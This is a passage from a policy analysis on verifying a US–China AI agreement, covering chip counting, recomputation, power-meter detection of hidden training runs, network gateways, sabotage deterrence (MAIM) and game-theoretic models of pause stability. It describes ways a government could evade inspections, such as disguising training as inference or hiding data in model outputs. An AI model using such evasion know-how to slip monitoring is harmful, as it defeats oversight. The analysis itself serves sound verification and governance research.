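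Inspectors with access to sites and sales records could confirm today that declared chips were where their owners said. They could probably also find any data centre with more than 10,000 H100s that nobody had tried to hide, but they could not rule out hidden clusters of a few thousand. If a government was actively hiding its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. McGuire's claim that an AI agreement with China would be impossible to verify is therefore too sweeping for a limit of 10²⁷, but hard to refute for a limit of 10²⁴.

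Governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Daley explains that checking a country's chips could show a rival how quickly that country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. If one government restricts access for this reason, the other has more cause for suspicion and may demand more access. Daley argues that no technical test can settle how much undeclared computing power is acceptable, so political leaders have to decide. Opponents of an agreement can present any remaining doubt as proof that nobody can verify it.

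### Why counting chips will get harder

Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use that ability. One reason is that more chips are going to more owners. Smuggled chips often leave no formal record, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 to 1 million H100s had probably been smuggled into China by late 2025. Governments that expect an agreement may also stockpile chips before it begins.

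If every new chip were registered, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once. Registering them all would require access to China's factories as well as TSMC's. If Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output is right, undercounting that output by just over 3 percent would hide enough chips for the training run of 10²⁶ operations. Secret factories are less of a worry for now, because advanced chipmaking is too large and complex to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot monitor.

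Better algorithms are a more serious threat. Scher and colleagues describe a threefold yearly reduction in the computing a model needs, which is at the low end of the estimates Barnett cites. The highest is sixtyfold. A model that takes 29,000 chips today would take 290 in about four years at the lower rate, or in just over one year at the higher rate. New chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, so a secret site would use less power as well. An agreement could restrict research, but Barnett considers progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse.

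Counting chips also does much less to control a dangerous model that already exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it. Nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, so inspectors would have to watch even very small clusters.

Barnett finds no clear point at which it would be too late to act, so recommends acting early. Governments could require location checks that owners can't switch off, keep chipmaking equipment in only a few countries, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips.

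American containment policy both helps and hinders efforts to find and count AI chips. The controls on chipmaking tools keep production concentrated, which makes new chips easier to count. When a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, an American register could include them. But if the November rule leads the company to use Huawei chips in China instead, the United States could count those chips only with Beijing's help.

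## Checking what declared chips are used for

Even a complete list of a country's AI chips would not show what the chips were computing. The same data centre can run finished models for customers (inference) or train new ones. Its owner could show which it was doing by handing over its code, training data and model weights, but a rival could then copy them. Inspectors therefore need to check whether a data centre is keeping to a limit while learning as little else as possible.

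In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues break this task into three questions about a declared data centre: whether the owner did the work it declared, whether that work followed the rules, and whether the chips did anything else. A cheat has to get past only one of these checks, so the system is about as reliable as the weakest of them.

### Following one training run

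Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and an American company declares a run of half that size. The run would occupy about 14,000 of the 20,000 H100s in a data centre for 100 days. The Chinese government wants to confirm that the run stayed within the limit and that the other chips were only serving customers.

During training, the company saves checkpoints (copies of the unfinished model), the training code and a record of the order in which it used its data. It keeps these files but sends the inspectors a hash of each one, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. Nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash, but any change to the file would change the hash, so the inspectors can later check whether the company has altered its records. Devices the company doesn't control also log the data centre's network traffic, power use or both.

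The inspectors then repeat random stretches of the run. They start from one checkpoint, apply the recorded code and data, and check whether they reach the next one. They do this on a small group of computers in a guarded room, which Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The inspectors supply and protect the chips, so they can trust the results. The company controls everything that leaves the room, so the inspectors learn little more than whether the run passed.

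A few thousand random checks can be enough to catch a company that falsifies its records, regardless of how many records there are. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) that 3,200 checks would give inspectors a 96 percent chance of catching a company that had falsified one record in a thousand.

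Recomputing rarely gives exactly the same numbers, because chips round their results and may add them up in a different order. Inspectors therefore have to accept small differences, which a cheat could exploit. A company might also invent records of training it never did, to account for chips that were doing something else. Researchers have devised tests for such forgeries, but Baker and colleagues list the need for better tests among the unsolved problems. Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace recomputation, but *OVIG* (2026), a paper on auditing outsourced training, describes them as still requiring too much computation for routine use on large models.

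Finally, the inspectors add up the chip time. Over 100 days, 20,000 chips provide 2 million chip-days. If the training run used 1.43 million and customers' requests used 500,000, then 70,000 remain unexplained. That is enough for about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a fortieth of the limit, so the company could not have hidden a banned run in that time. If the gap were larger, Baker and colleagues propose that the inspectors first ask for an explanation. They could then open an investigation, demand more intrusive checks or call for a temporary shutdown of the chips.

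The same records help enforce rules on safety testing. A hash of the final weights lets inspectors confirm that the model they test is the one the company trained and later released, but they can't use it to judge whether the test is any good. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the science of testing models is still at an early stage.

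### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues sort the possible checks into six layers. They think each layer, if fully developed, could provide meaningful evidence of compliance by itself.

| Layer | What it could reveal alone | Main weakness | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code and data each chip used | Skilled attackers can probably defeat them, and a rival may have made the chip | Early versions in current chips |
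| Devices that record network traffic | Data exchanges that don't fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Designs |
| Power meters and other sensors, combined with recomputation | Energy use or chip time that the declared work can't explain | Small violations fit within the margin of error | Laboratory tests and simulations |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Ready to set up |
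| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other or the records | People may lie successfully | Ready to set up |
| National intelligence | Secret sites, purchases and communications | Other countries can't easily check the findings | In use for other weapons |

Combining layers makes cheating harder. If three independent layers each missed a violation 30 percent of the time, all three would miss it only 2.7 percent of the time. The real figure would be higher, because some problems would weaken several layers at once. For example, network devices and power meters may both rely on the same trusted cluster, and a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

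### Checks built into chips

A chip that reported its own activity would give inspectors the clearest view. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved basic software, which could keep a signed record of every job. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without showing the data to each other. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of it, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot to test an Anthropic model confidentially.

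The partners in that pilot wanted it to work. A government trying to cheat would have the chips in its own buildings and could attack them for years. Baker and colleagues note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these technologies. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The world now has about 20 million frontier AI chips. Americans would also have to trust reports from Huawei's chips, and the Chinese would have to trust reports from Nvidia's.

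Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop. It would then take another four years for enough of them to come into use. Ansari suggests aiming for chips that show when they have been tampered with, since no chip can withstand every attack. Inspectors would still have to examine a sample.

A separate security processor could sit beside each AI chip instead, in a case that protects it from tampering. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

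### What power meters can detect

Inspectors can measure a chip's power use without relying on anything inside it. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Software trained on the recordings could tell training from inference and from non-AI computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not encountered. Training stands out mainly because each step ends by updating the model's weights, which inference doesn't require.

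Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. Their software caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time without prior examples of them. It caught the hardest one only 48 to 88 percent of the time. After they added a rule specifically for detecting the weight update, it caught that one at least 98 percent of the time. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

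A real cheat might use a disguise that nobody had anticipated. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) therefore trained a detector only on permitted work, so that it would flag everything else. On one H200 GPU, it caught all 188 hidden bursts of training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The detector's weak point is the recording of permitted work it learns from. If inspectors forget to include a legitimate activity, the detector may raise constant false alarms, so they will notice the mistake. But if the owner secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can miss later training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson also used a model with only 168 million parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

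One meter on a building's power supply would be more practical than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls. In a simulation reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a meter taking two readings a second detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data. The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the meter still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way within a day. In small experiments, this disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computing to get the same result. Nobody has tried the method on a real data centre, where other machines with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

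Detecting training is easier than measuring how much computing took place, because the energy needed for one operation depends on settings that the owner controls. The same three researchers, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate β, the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading can't rule out. They express it as a fraction of what the machine could do if it spent all its time on the declared kind of work. If the declared work takes up a fraction h of that capacity, then

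β(h) = min[sh + b, (1 − h)γ]

The first expression is the limit set by energy, where s is the uncertainty in the declared work's energy use, relative to the energy use of hidden work, and b is the uncertainty in the machine's background power use. The second expression is the limit set by time, where γ is how many times faster the chip can do the hidden work's arithmetic than the declared work's. More declared work therefore lets a cheat hide more energy use but leaves less chip time for hidden work.

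On Nvidia's A100, the worst case came at h = 0.42 and γ = 2, which gives β = 0.58 × 2 = 1.16, so a power meter alone could miss work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. This is a cautious upper bound, but the researchers also constructed a schedule that would hide work equal to at least 0.41 times that capacity.

The meter is much more useful when combined with recomputation, in which inspectors repeat the declared work under known conditions. This reduced β to as little as 0.059. If that figure held for a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the uncertainty would equal 5,900 chips, which could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Inspectors could therefore rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations, but not one of 2 × 10²⁵, which is twenty times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

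### A gateway for network traffic

Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of a data centre. It would sit on every data cable between the building and the outside world, hash the content of all traffic in both directions, and send inspectors only the hashes. Inspectors could later choose some of the hashes and require the owner to produce the matching data in a trusted cluster. The gateway would also overwrite the parts of a message that could carry a hidden signal, and send messages at fixed times so that their timing could not carry one.

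Neither government would need to trust a processor supplied by the other. Simple optical splitters would give each side its own copy of the signals in the cables, so it could check what the other's equipment was doing. When the gateway needed random numbers, both sides would contribute to them and neither could choose the result.

The largest remaining leak is through the AI's own answers. Because recomputation has to tolerate small differences, an owner could hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes recomputation exact could prevent most of this leakage, and DeepSeek has published such software.

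Nobody has built the gateway yet, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. Guards would have to make sure the building had no other connection, such as a hidden radio. Even a perfect gateway would not stop anyone from running a secret model inside the data centre on a problem whose answer fits in a very short message.

### Inspectors in place of new technology

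Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart review need years of research before anyone could use them. But the two researchers think governments could verify many agreements soon, because physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. For example, governments could count chips in person and watch them with cameras instead of relying on secure location checks.

Inspectors could also restrict what a data centre can do. In one arrangement, each group of 128 chips would have fast internal connections but only a slow link to the rest of the building. The link could carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when many groups train one model. Inspectors would need to examine and guard the cables but would not need to see any code.

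An inspector standing beside a server can't see what it is computing, and recomputation requires a facility that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A government that relied on inspectors would need less new technology, but it would have to negotiate harder because physical access exposes secrets.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes resident auditors for AI developers and cites a precedent: the United States has kept full-time government inspectors at each of its nuclear power plants since 1978. The paper also suggests paying whistleblowers and offering their families asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

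### Research, small experiments and military use

Limits on research are harder to check than limits on training. Scher cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the technical innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less computing power than eight H100s provide. Groups of chips that small fall below the draft treaty's threshold for declaration.

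Many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test its ideas, and larger experiments are easier to notice. The project would also need some of the few people with the right skills, and inspectors could focus on those people.

Scher lists 28 measures that could help. Known developers could register sensitive research plans in advance and let an AI system search their code for banned work, so that inspectors would see only possible violations. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the declared research didn't explain. To find secret projects, they would depend more on informants, searches and intelligence agencies. Some measures are very intrusive, such as monitoring software on researchers' computers and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening people.

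Scher guesses that a criminal ban would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, since most companies and researchers obey the law. The ban may have that effect on private research, but people in a secret government programme would be following orders. AI systems may also take over much of the research. Inspectors could monitor AI systems more closely than human researchers, and with fewer legal objections, but a government could copy and hide these systems more easily.

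Small-scale use of a finished model raises a similar problem. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for months. The power used by anything smaller could fall within a meter's margin of error, and so few people might know about the work that none would report it. They think only checks inside chips or on the network might detect it.

Military use may be the hardest to check, because a specialised military system may need few chips and a general one looks like any other model. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) points out that the same model can write a legal brief, draft fraudulent emails and help design proteins on the same day, with no change an inspector could see. A power meter could show that a military data centre was running a model, but not whether the model was choosing targets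 or planning deliveries.

The understanding between Trump and Xi on keeping humans involved in military decisions would be especially hard to verify. No sensor can show whether an officer seriously considered an AI's recommendation before approving it. Detailed records of the decision might, but armed forces are unlikely to let a rival read them.

### The dispute over feasibility

Dodge, a defence scholar, and Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, conclude that meaningful verification is "almost impossible against an adversary regime". Scher and Thiergart consider it "likely feasible, even if it is needed very soon", provided governments have the political will and the countries under inspection take part.

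Part of the disagreement is about what inspectors would have to verify. Dodge and Hochberg are mainly concerned with what AI can do and how people use it. Scher and Thiergart focus on where the chips are, whether they are being used for a large training run, and whether tests of a model are genuine. A company could obey a limit on computing operations and still build a dangerous model with better methods. The R Street Institute similarly objects to counting a model's parameters because the number is a poor guide to its abilities. These objections are good reasons to doubt that such limits would keep people safe, but they don't show that inspectors couldn't enforce the limits.

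The two sides also make opposite assumptions about China. Scher and Thiergart assume that both governments want an agreement enough to open their data centres. Dodge and Hochberg believe that China would sign intending to cheat, while American companies would have to obey. If China refused inspectors access to its data centres, they would lose the access that is supposed to make up for the missing technology. If it let them in, Dodge and Hochberg's claim that computing time is not "amenable to inspections" would be hard to defend, because recomputation and power meters can measure it at least roughly.

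Dodge and Hochberg also cite chip smuggling and chip rentals as evidence that nobody could enforce an AI agreement. Yet they want the United States to control the same chips more strictly, including those already abroad, which would also require officials to track them. They could reply that export controls slow China down even if some chips get through, whereas an agreement that one country breaks holds back only the other. The R Street Institute raises the same objection to an agreement.

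The strength of that argument depends on how much a country could gain from cheating that inspectors would miss. If a secret run of 10²⁴ operations could give China a decisive advantage, present methods are inadequate. If it would take 10²⁶, a combination of meters, recomputation and inspections might be good enough for the data centres that inspectors can enter.

Researchers disagree less about the technology's present state. Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic, but they expect that cheats could get round both chip features and external devices until research makes substantial progress. Ansari finds that the hardware a treaty would need most is the least developed. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore have to rely mostly on inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

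Daley recommends starting joint tests before the two governments fix their negotiating positions. Government agencies, AI laboratories, chipmakers and independent scientists would measure what each system can detect, how quickly, and which secrets it reveals. The tests could begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones, so neither government would have to accept a limit on its AI first.

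## What happens after cheating is detected

If inspectors discover a secret data centre during a joint pause, the other country is protected only if it still has time to respond. American officials made this point about nuclear weapons in a 1989 paper on START, a treaty to reduce American and Soviet arsenals. They treated detecting a violation, judging its military importance and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites that paper and calculates how much time countries would have if one of them broke a pause in AI development.

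The response window is the time a country has to act before the cheater's gain becomes decisive. It can shrink while an agreement is in force. In Gan's main example, a country that is behind and cheats at the start of a pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If inspectors find the cheating after ten months, the leader has two months left to act. If the same country started cheating a year into the pause, it would need only 8.6 months, so inspectors who took ten months to find the cheating would be too late.

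### Resuming development, cutting off chips and sanctions

The simplest response is to resume development. A country can do this without allies and without attacking anyone, and it keeps the cheater from pulling ahead unopposed. But the threat to resume works only if the government would rather join a dangerous race than let its rival race alone. In the earlier worked example, a government that rated the harm from a catastrophe above 8 would hold back even if its rival raced, so its threat would not be credible. A country that fears a catastrophe is therefore more willing to sign a pause, but that fear can make it less able to enforce one.

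Cutting off chips is slower. McGuire estimates that it would take a few years to work fully, while Gan's windows are a year or less. An American cloud company could cut off rented computing power at once, but a government that planned to cheat would probably avoid relying on it. In Gan's simulations, reducing the follower's research speed by 25 percent from the start lengthens its catch-up time only from 12 months to 13.5. Cutting either the follower's research speed or the ideas it gets from the leader by 10 percent would add about 0.6 months. Better security at American AI companies could therefore delay China about as long as a chip embargo. If the United States cheated, China would have no chips to withhold, and its nearest equivalent would be its control of rare earths.

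Sanctions punish a violation but don't stop it. A government that expected superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage might also expect to escape the punishment. Sanctions are better suited to lesser breaches, such as a false declaration or a refused inspection, where restarting the race would be a disproportionate response.

### Threatening the cheat's AI projects

A government could also sabotage the secret project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They argued that no great power would let a rival build AI capable of dominating it. Each would sabotage the other's project before it succeeded, and because both know this, neither would try to build such an AI. The name recalls mutual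 assured destruction, but MAIM relies on attacking first rather than on retaliating after an attack, as nuclear deterrence does.

The attacks would escalate in steps. A government might begin by secretly spoiling training runs, then move to overt cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. To reduce the danger of war, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain these steps in advance, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them. Their main example of a project that would justify sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people.

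Critics doubt that a foreign government could tell when a recursion had begun. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that AI tools speed up research gradually, so a developer could approach full automation in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They add that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid is much easier to notice than a gradual change in how a laboratory does research.

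Sabotage may also achieve too little. After an attack, developers can go back to their last good checkpoint. According to MIRI, even the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country which protected its project against attack would have less to spend on research. They also think a powerful state could block the supply of AI hardware for months or years.

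The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage would not be credible. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with both sides studying uncertain evidence for a reason to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. The race does create the temptation to attack, but a government that had publicly promised sabotage would find it harder to wait for better evidence.

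This kind of deterrence also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep models from terrorists but open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Companies could unintentionally upset this balance by improving their security against thieves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that technological advances could make deterrence temporary.

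Mazarr proposes the opposite policy, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects and each would make its own society and data centres harder to harm. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends deterring conflict through resilience. Resilience would make a surprise attack less tempting, but Mazarr's plan includes hiding and dispersing AI facilities, which would make an agreement to limit them much harder to verify.

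A threat of sabotage is more useful for enforcing an agreement than for replacing one. MIRI recommends setting limits much earlier, at chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, where violations are easier to see. An agreement could define those limits and give inspectors the access that countries would otherwise have to obtain by threats under MAIM. The delay caused by sabotage would also be more useful, because a country that had kept to a pause might need only a few extra months to restart its own work. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves describe deterrence as scaffolding for enforceable agreements. Sabotage would still risk war, so most governments would probably try everything else first.

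### Why the response window shrinks during a pause

Gan's model shows how a pause can become harder to enforce even if both countries obey it. In the main example, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their models for 36 months. F is the leader's capability and B the follower's. The scale runs from 0, for AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader is at 0 when the pause begins. The follower's speed is

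dB/dt = a · e^(γt) · φ(B)/φ(0) + δ · max(F − B, 0)

The first term is the follower's own research. Its base speed is a, and it grows at the rate γ as the follower adds computing power. The function φ measures how much models of a given capability speed up research. The second term is diffusion, the progress the follower makes by learning from the leader. It closes a fraction δ of the gap each month and stops once the follower catches up.

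In the baseline, δ is 10.6 percent and diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. If the leader stops and the follower continues, there is less and less left to learn, so the follower slows down as it catches up. With a constant research speed and a starting gap G, it would need

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months to close the gap. This is how a lead of six months can protect a halted leader for 12. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the values of a and δ to match them.

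During the pause, both countries keep building data centres. Computing power doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only every year because of diminishing returns. A follower that cheats in month 24 starts from the same capability as one that cheats on the first day, but with 16 times the computing power and four times the research capacity. It catches up in 5.74 months instead of 12, even though a comparison of the two countries' models would show no change in the leader's advantage.

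### When monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth

Gan then asks whether both governments would pay for enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. The payoffs below are the same for both countries.

| Outcome | Payoff before monitoring costs |
|---|---|
| Both keep the pause (P) | 2.5 |
| This country advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond in time (X) | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 1.0 |
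| This country waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

These payoffs combine the value of survival (1), the value of full strategic control (4), the risk of a catastrophe and the cost of development. The risk is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. If both pause, each has half the control, so each country's payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, where 0.2 is the cost of pausing. Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma.

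If a country cheats, monitoring produces an average of m findings a month, all of them true. The chance of a finding within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If the finding comes in time, the honest country restarts and both end up in a race. Otherwise the cheat gets the breakout payoff. Cheating doesn't pay if m is at least ξ/w, where

ξ = ln[(X − R) / (P − R)]

measures the temptation to cheat. In the example, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.

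Each country pays η for each unit of m. It will join only if the pause is still worth at least as much as a race after it has paid, so m can't exceed (P − R)/η. An agreement can therefore hold only if, for both countries,

ξ/w ≤ (P − R)/η

The monitoring needed to deter a breakout must cost no more than either country gains from cooperating. Gan sets η at 27, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month, or about one every 18 months. At that rate, the shortest window in which monitoring can deter a breakout is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9.

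| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff after monitoring costs | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

By month 24, enough monitoring is still technically possible, but it would leave each country with 0.70, less than the 1.0 it expects from a race. Even before then, the agreement holds only if each country trusts the other to comply, because racing is also a stable outcome.

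The monitoring in this example is surprisingly weak, since inspectors would catch only 32 percent of breakouts in time at the start of the pause. That is enough to deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, because it would lose much more by being caught than it would gain by succeeding. But it would not reassure a government that doubted its rival calculates this way. Catching 90 percent in time would require 0.19 findings a month under the same formula, more than three times what either country would pay for.

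### Which assumptions set the date

Gan describes the inputs as a scenario and says no evidence guides the values given to survival and control, so the date when cooperation fails is not a forecast. It is more useful to see how far that date moves when one assumption changes.

| Change from the baseline | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
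| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Progress from 0 to 1 on the capability scale takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| Diffusion supplies 41 percent of the follower's initial progress | 2.5 |
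| The follower keeps pace through its own research alone | Never holds |
| The leader expects 55 percent of the control after a race | 10.8 |

The cost of monitoring and the growth of computing power matter much more than how quickly AI would advance at full speed. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold for as long as the model applies. After month 31.8, a country that cheated could not catch up before the scheduled end of the pause.

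Matched safety research helps by making the pause more valuable. Gan uses a simulation to lower the estimated risk of a catastrophe during the pause from 10 percent to 6.8 percent, but leaves the risks of cheating and racing unchanged. Leaving them unchanged seems optimistic, since a country that broke the agreement would keep the safety knowledge it had already gained.

Each month's delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months. Governments may take longer to respond than the table allows for. The American investigation of Megaspeed, for example, has already lasted about two years. A country that took that long to respond to a breakout would miss every window in Gan's example, so it would need to decide in advance what evidence would lead it to restart.

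The result also depends on how much China learns from American developers, which is still disputed in the debate over distillation. If Chinese companies could keep pace mostly through their own research, they would catch up with a halted leader sooner. An agreement between equals is harder still, because any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. Gan finds that such an agreement can last until month 12.4 if a breakout needs 12 months of full-speed progress to become decisive, but can't start at all if it needs only six.

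The meaning of a decisive breakout is also open to dispute. Gan assumes that the leader loses its position when the follower overtakes it. But in the same simulation, the leader still reaches the top of the scale first even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months. A follower's breakout would matter only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, perhaps for a military attack.

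Greater danger doesn't always help deter cheating. Gan tests the much higher risks from the physical part of the model, in which racing from the start brings an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At those risks, the leader would at first rather wait than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the leader's threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4.

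Plan A's five-year pause would run past every date in the table, although it would begin at a higher level of capability. Negotiators could schedule an earlier restart or require faster detection as the pause went on. They could also limit new data centres, since the window shrinks only because computing power keeps growing. Gan doesn't model that option, and it would require both countries to give up much more.

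### Detecting violations or blocking them in hardware

If chips could block forbidden work, a quick response would matter less. *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares two uses of an AI chip with a built-in security processor. In a verification-based agreement, the processor only reports what the chip has done, and governments decide how to respond. In a ruleset-based agreement, it also enforces common rules, for instance by blocking the training of a model above a certain size until the model has passed safety tests. No single government could change the rules, because the chip would accept only updates signed by all or most of the members.

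Aarne and Petrie give a simple condition for either agreement to be stable. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of both losing a race and suffering a catastrophe at 0. V is the value of winning, p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first country to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Cheating doesn't pay if

V(1 − p)q < 1

With V at 1.5 and p at 10 percent, the agreement is stable if q is below 74 percent. With V at 2, the limit falls to 56 percent. The temptation to cheat is probably stronger than in the model, because most governments would consider losing to a rival less bad than a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.5, the limit with V at 1.5 would fall from 74 to 61 percent.

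The choice of hardware mainly affects q. Under a verification-based agreement, a country that detects cheating can immediately resume development on its own unrestricted chips. The cheating country therefore gains little, and q stays fairly close to 50 percent. But the agreement can also collapse suddenly, with both countries using large stocks of chips for work it had banned.

Chips that enforce the rules prevent that sudden collapse, but they could make a successful violation much worse. A government might find a flaw that let it unlock its own chips while its rival's stayed locked. It could then refuse to sign any change to the rules, and the rival would need time to break into its own hardware. In Gan's terms, that delay adds to the time needed to restart, and increasing the restart time is one of the quickest ways to shorten an agreement.

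Rules for updates create a related problem. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each update should expire after perhaps three months, so that everyone must install the latest rules. If both governments had to approve an extension, either could shut down all the chips by refusing. If only one had to approve, a government could publicly accept stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of its own data centres.

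Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable than one enforced in hardware. They make an exception if a country could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules, before anyone could respond, but they don't find this very plausible at present. Their argument is convincing for two powerful countries that can each restart quickly. Hardware enforcement looks more useful against companies and criminals, who would have more trouble breaking into thousands of chips. Governments could also combine the two, for example by using expiring licences to disable chips reported as lost.

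### False alarms and ambiguous evidence

Gan assumes that every finding is true and that both countries accept it. Real evidence would be less clear. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing to superintelligence, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. They could also miss an advance in algorithms that needed few new chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly for this reason.

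False alarms can outnumber real ones even if the monitoring is good. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a country cheats in a given year. Inspectors detect cheating 80 percent of the time, but they also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of honest years. When an alarm sounds, the chance that the country is cheating is only about 30 percent. If inspectors reduced the false alarm rate to 1 percent, that chance would rise to about 81 percent.

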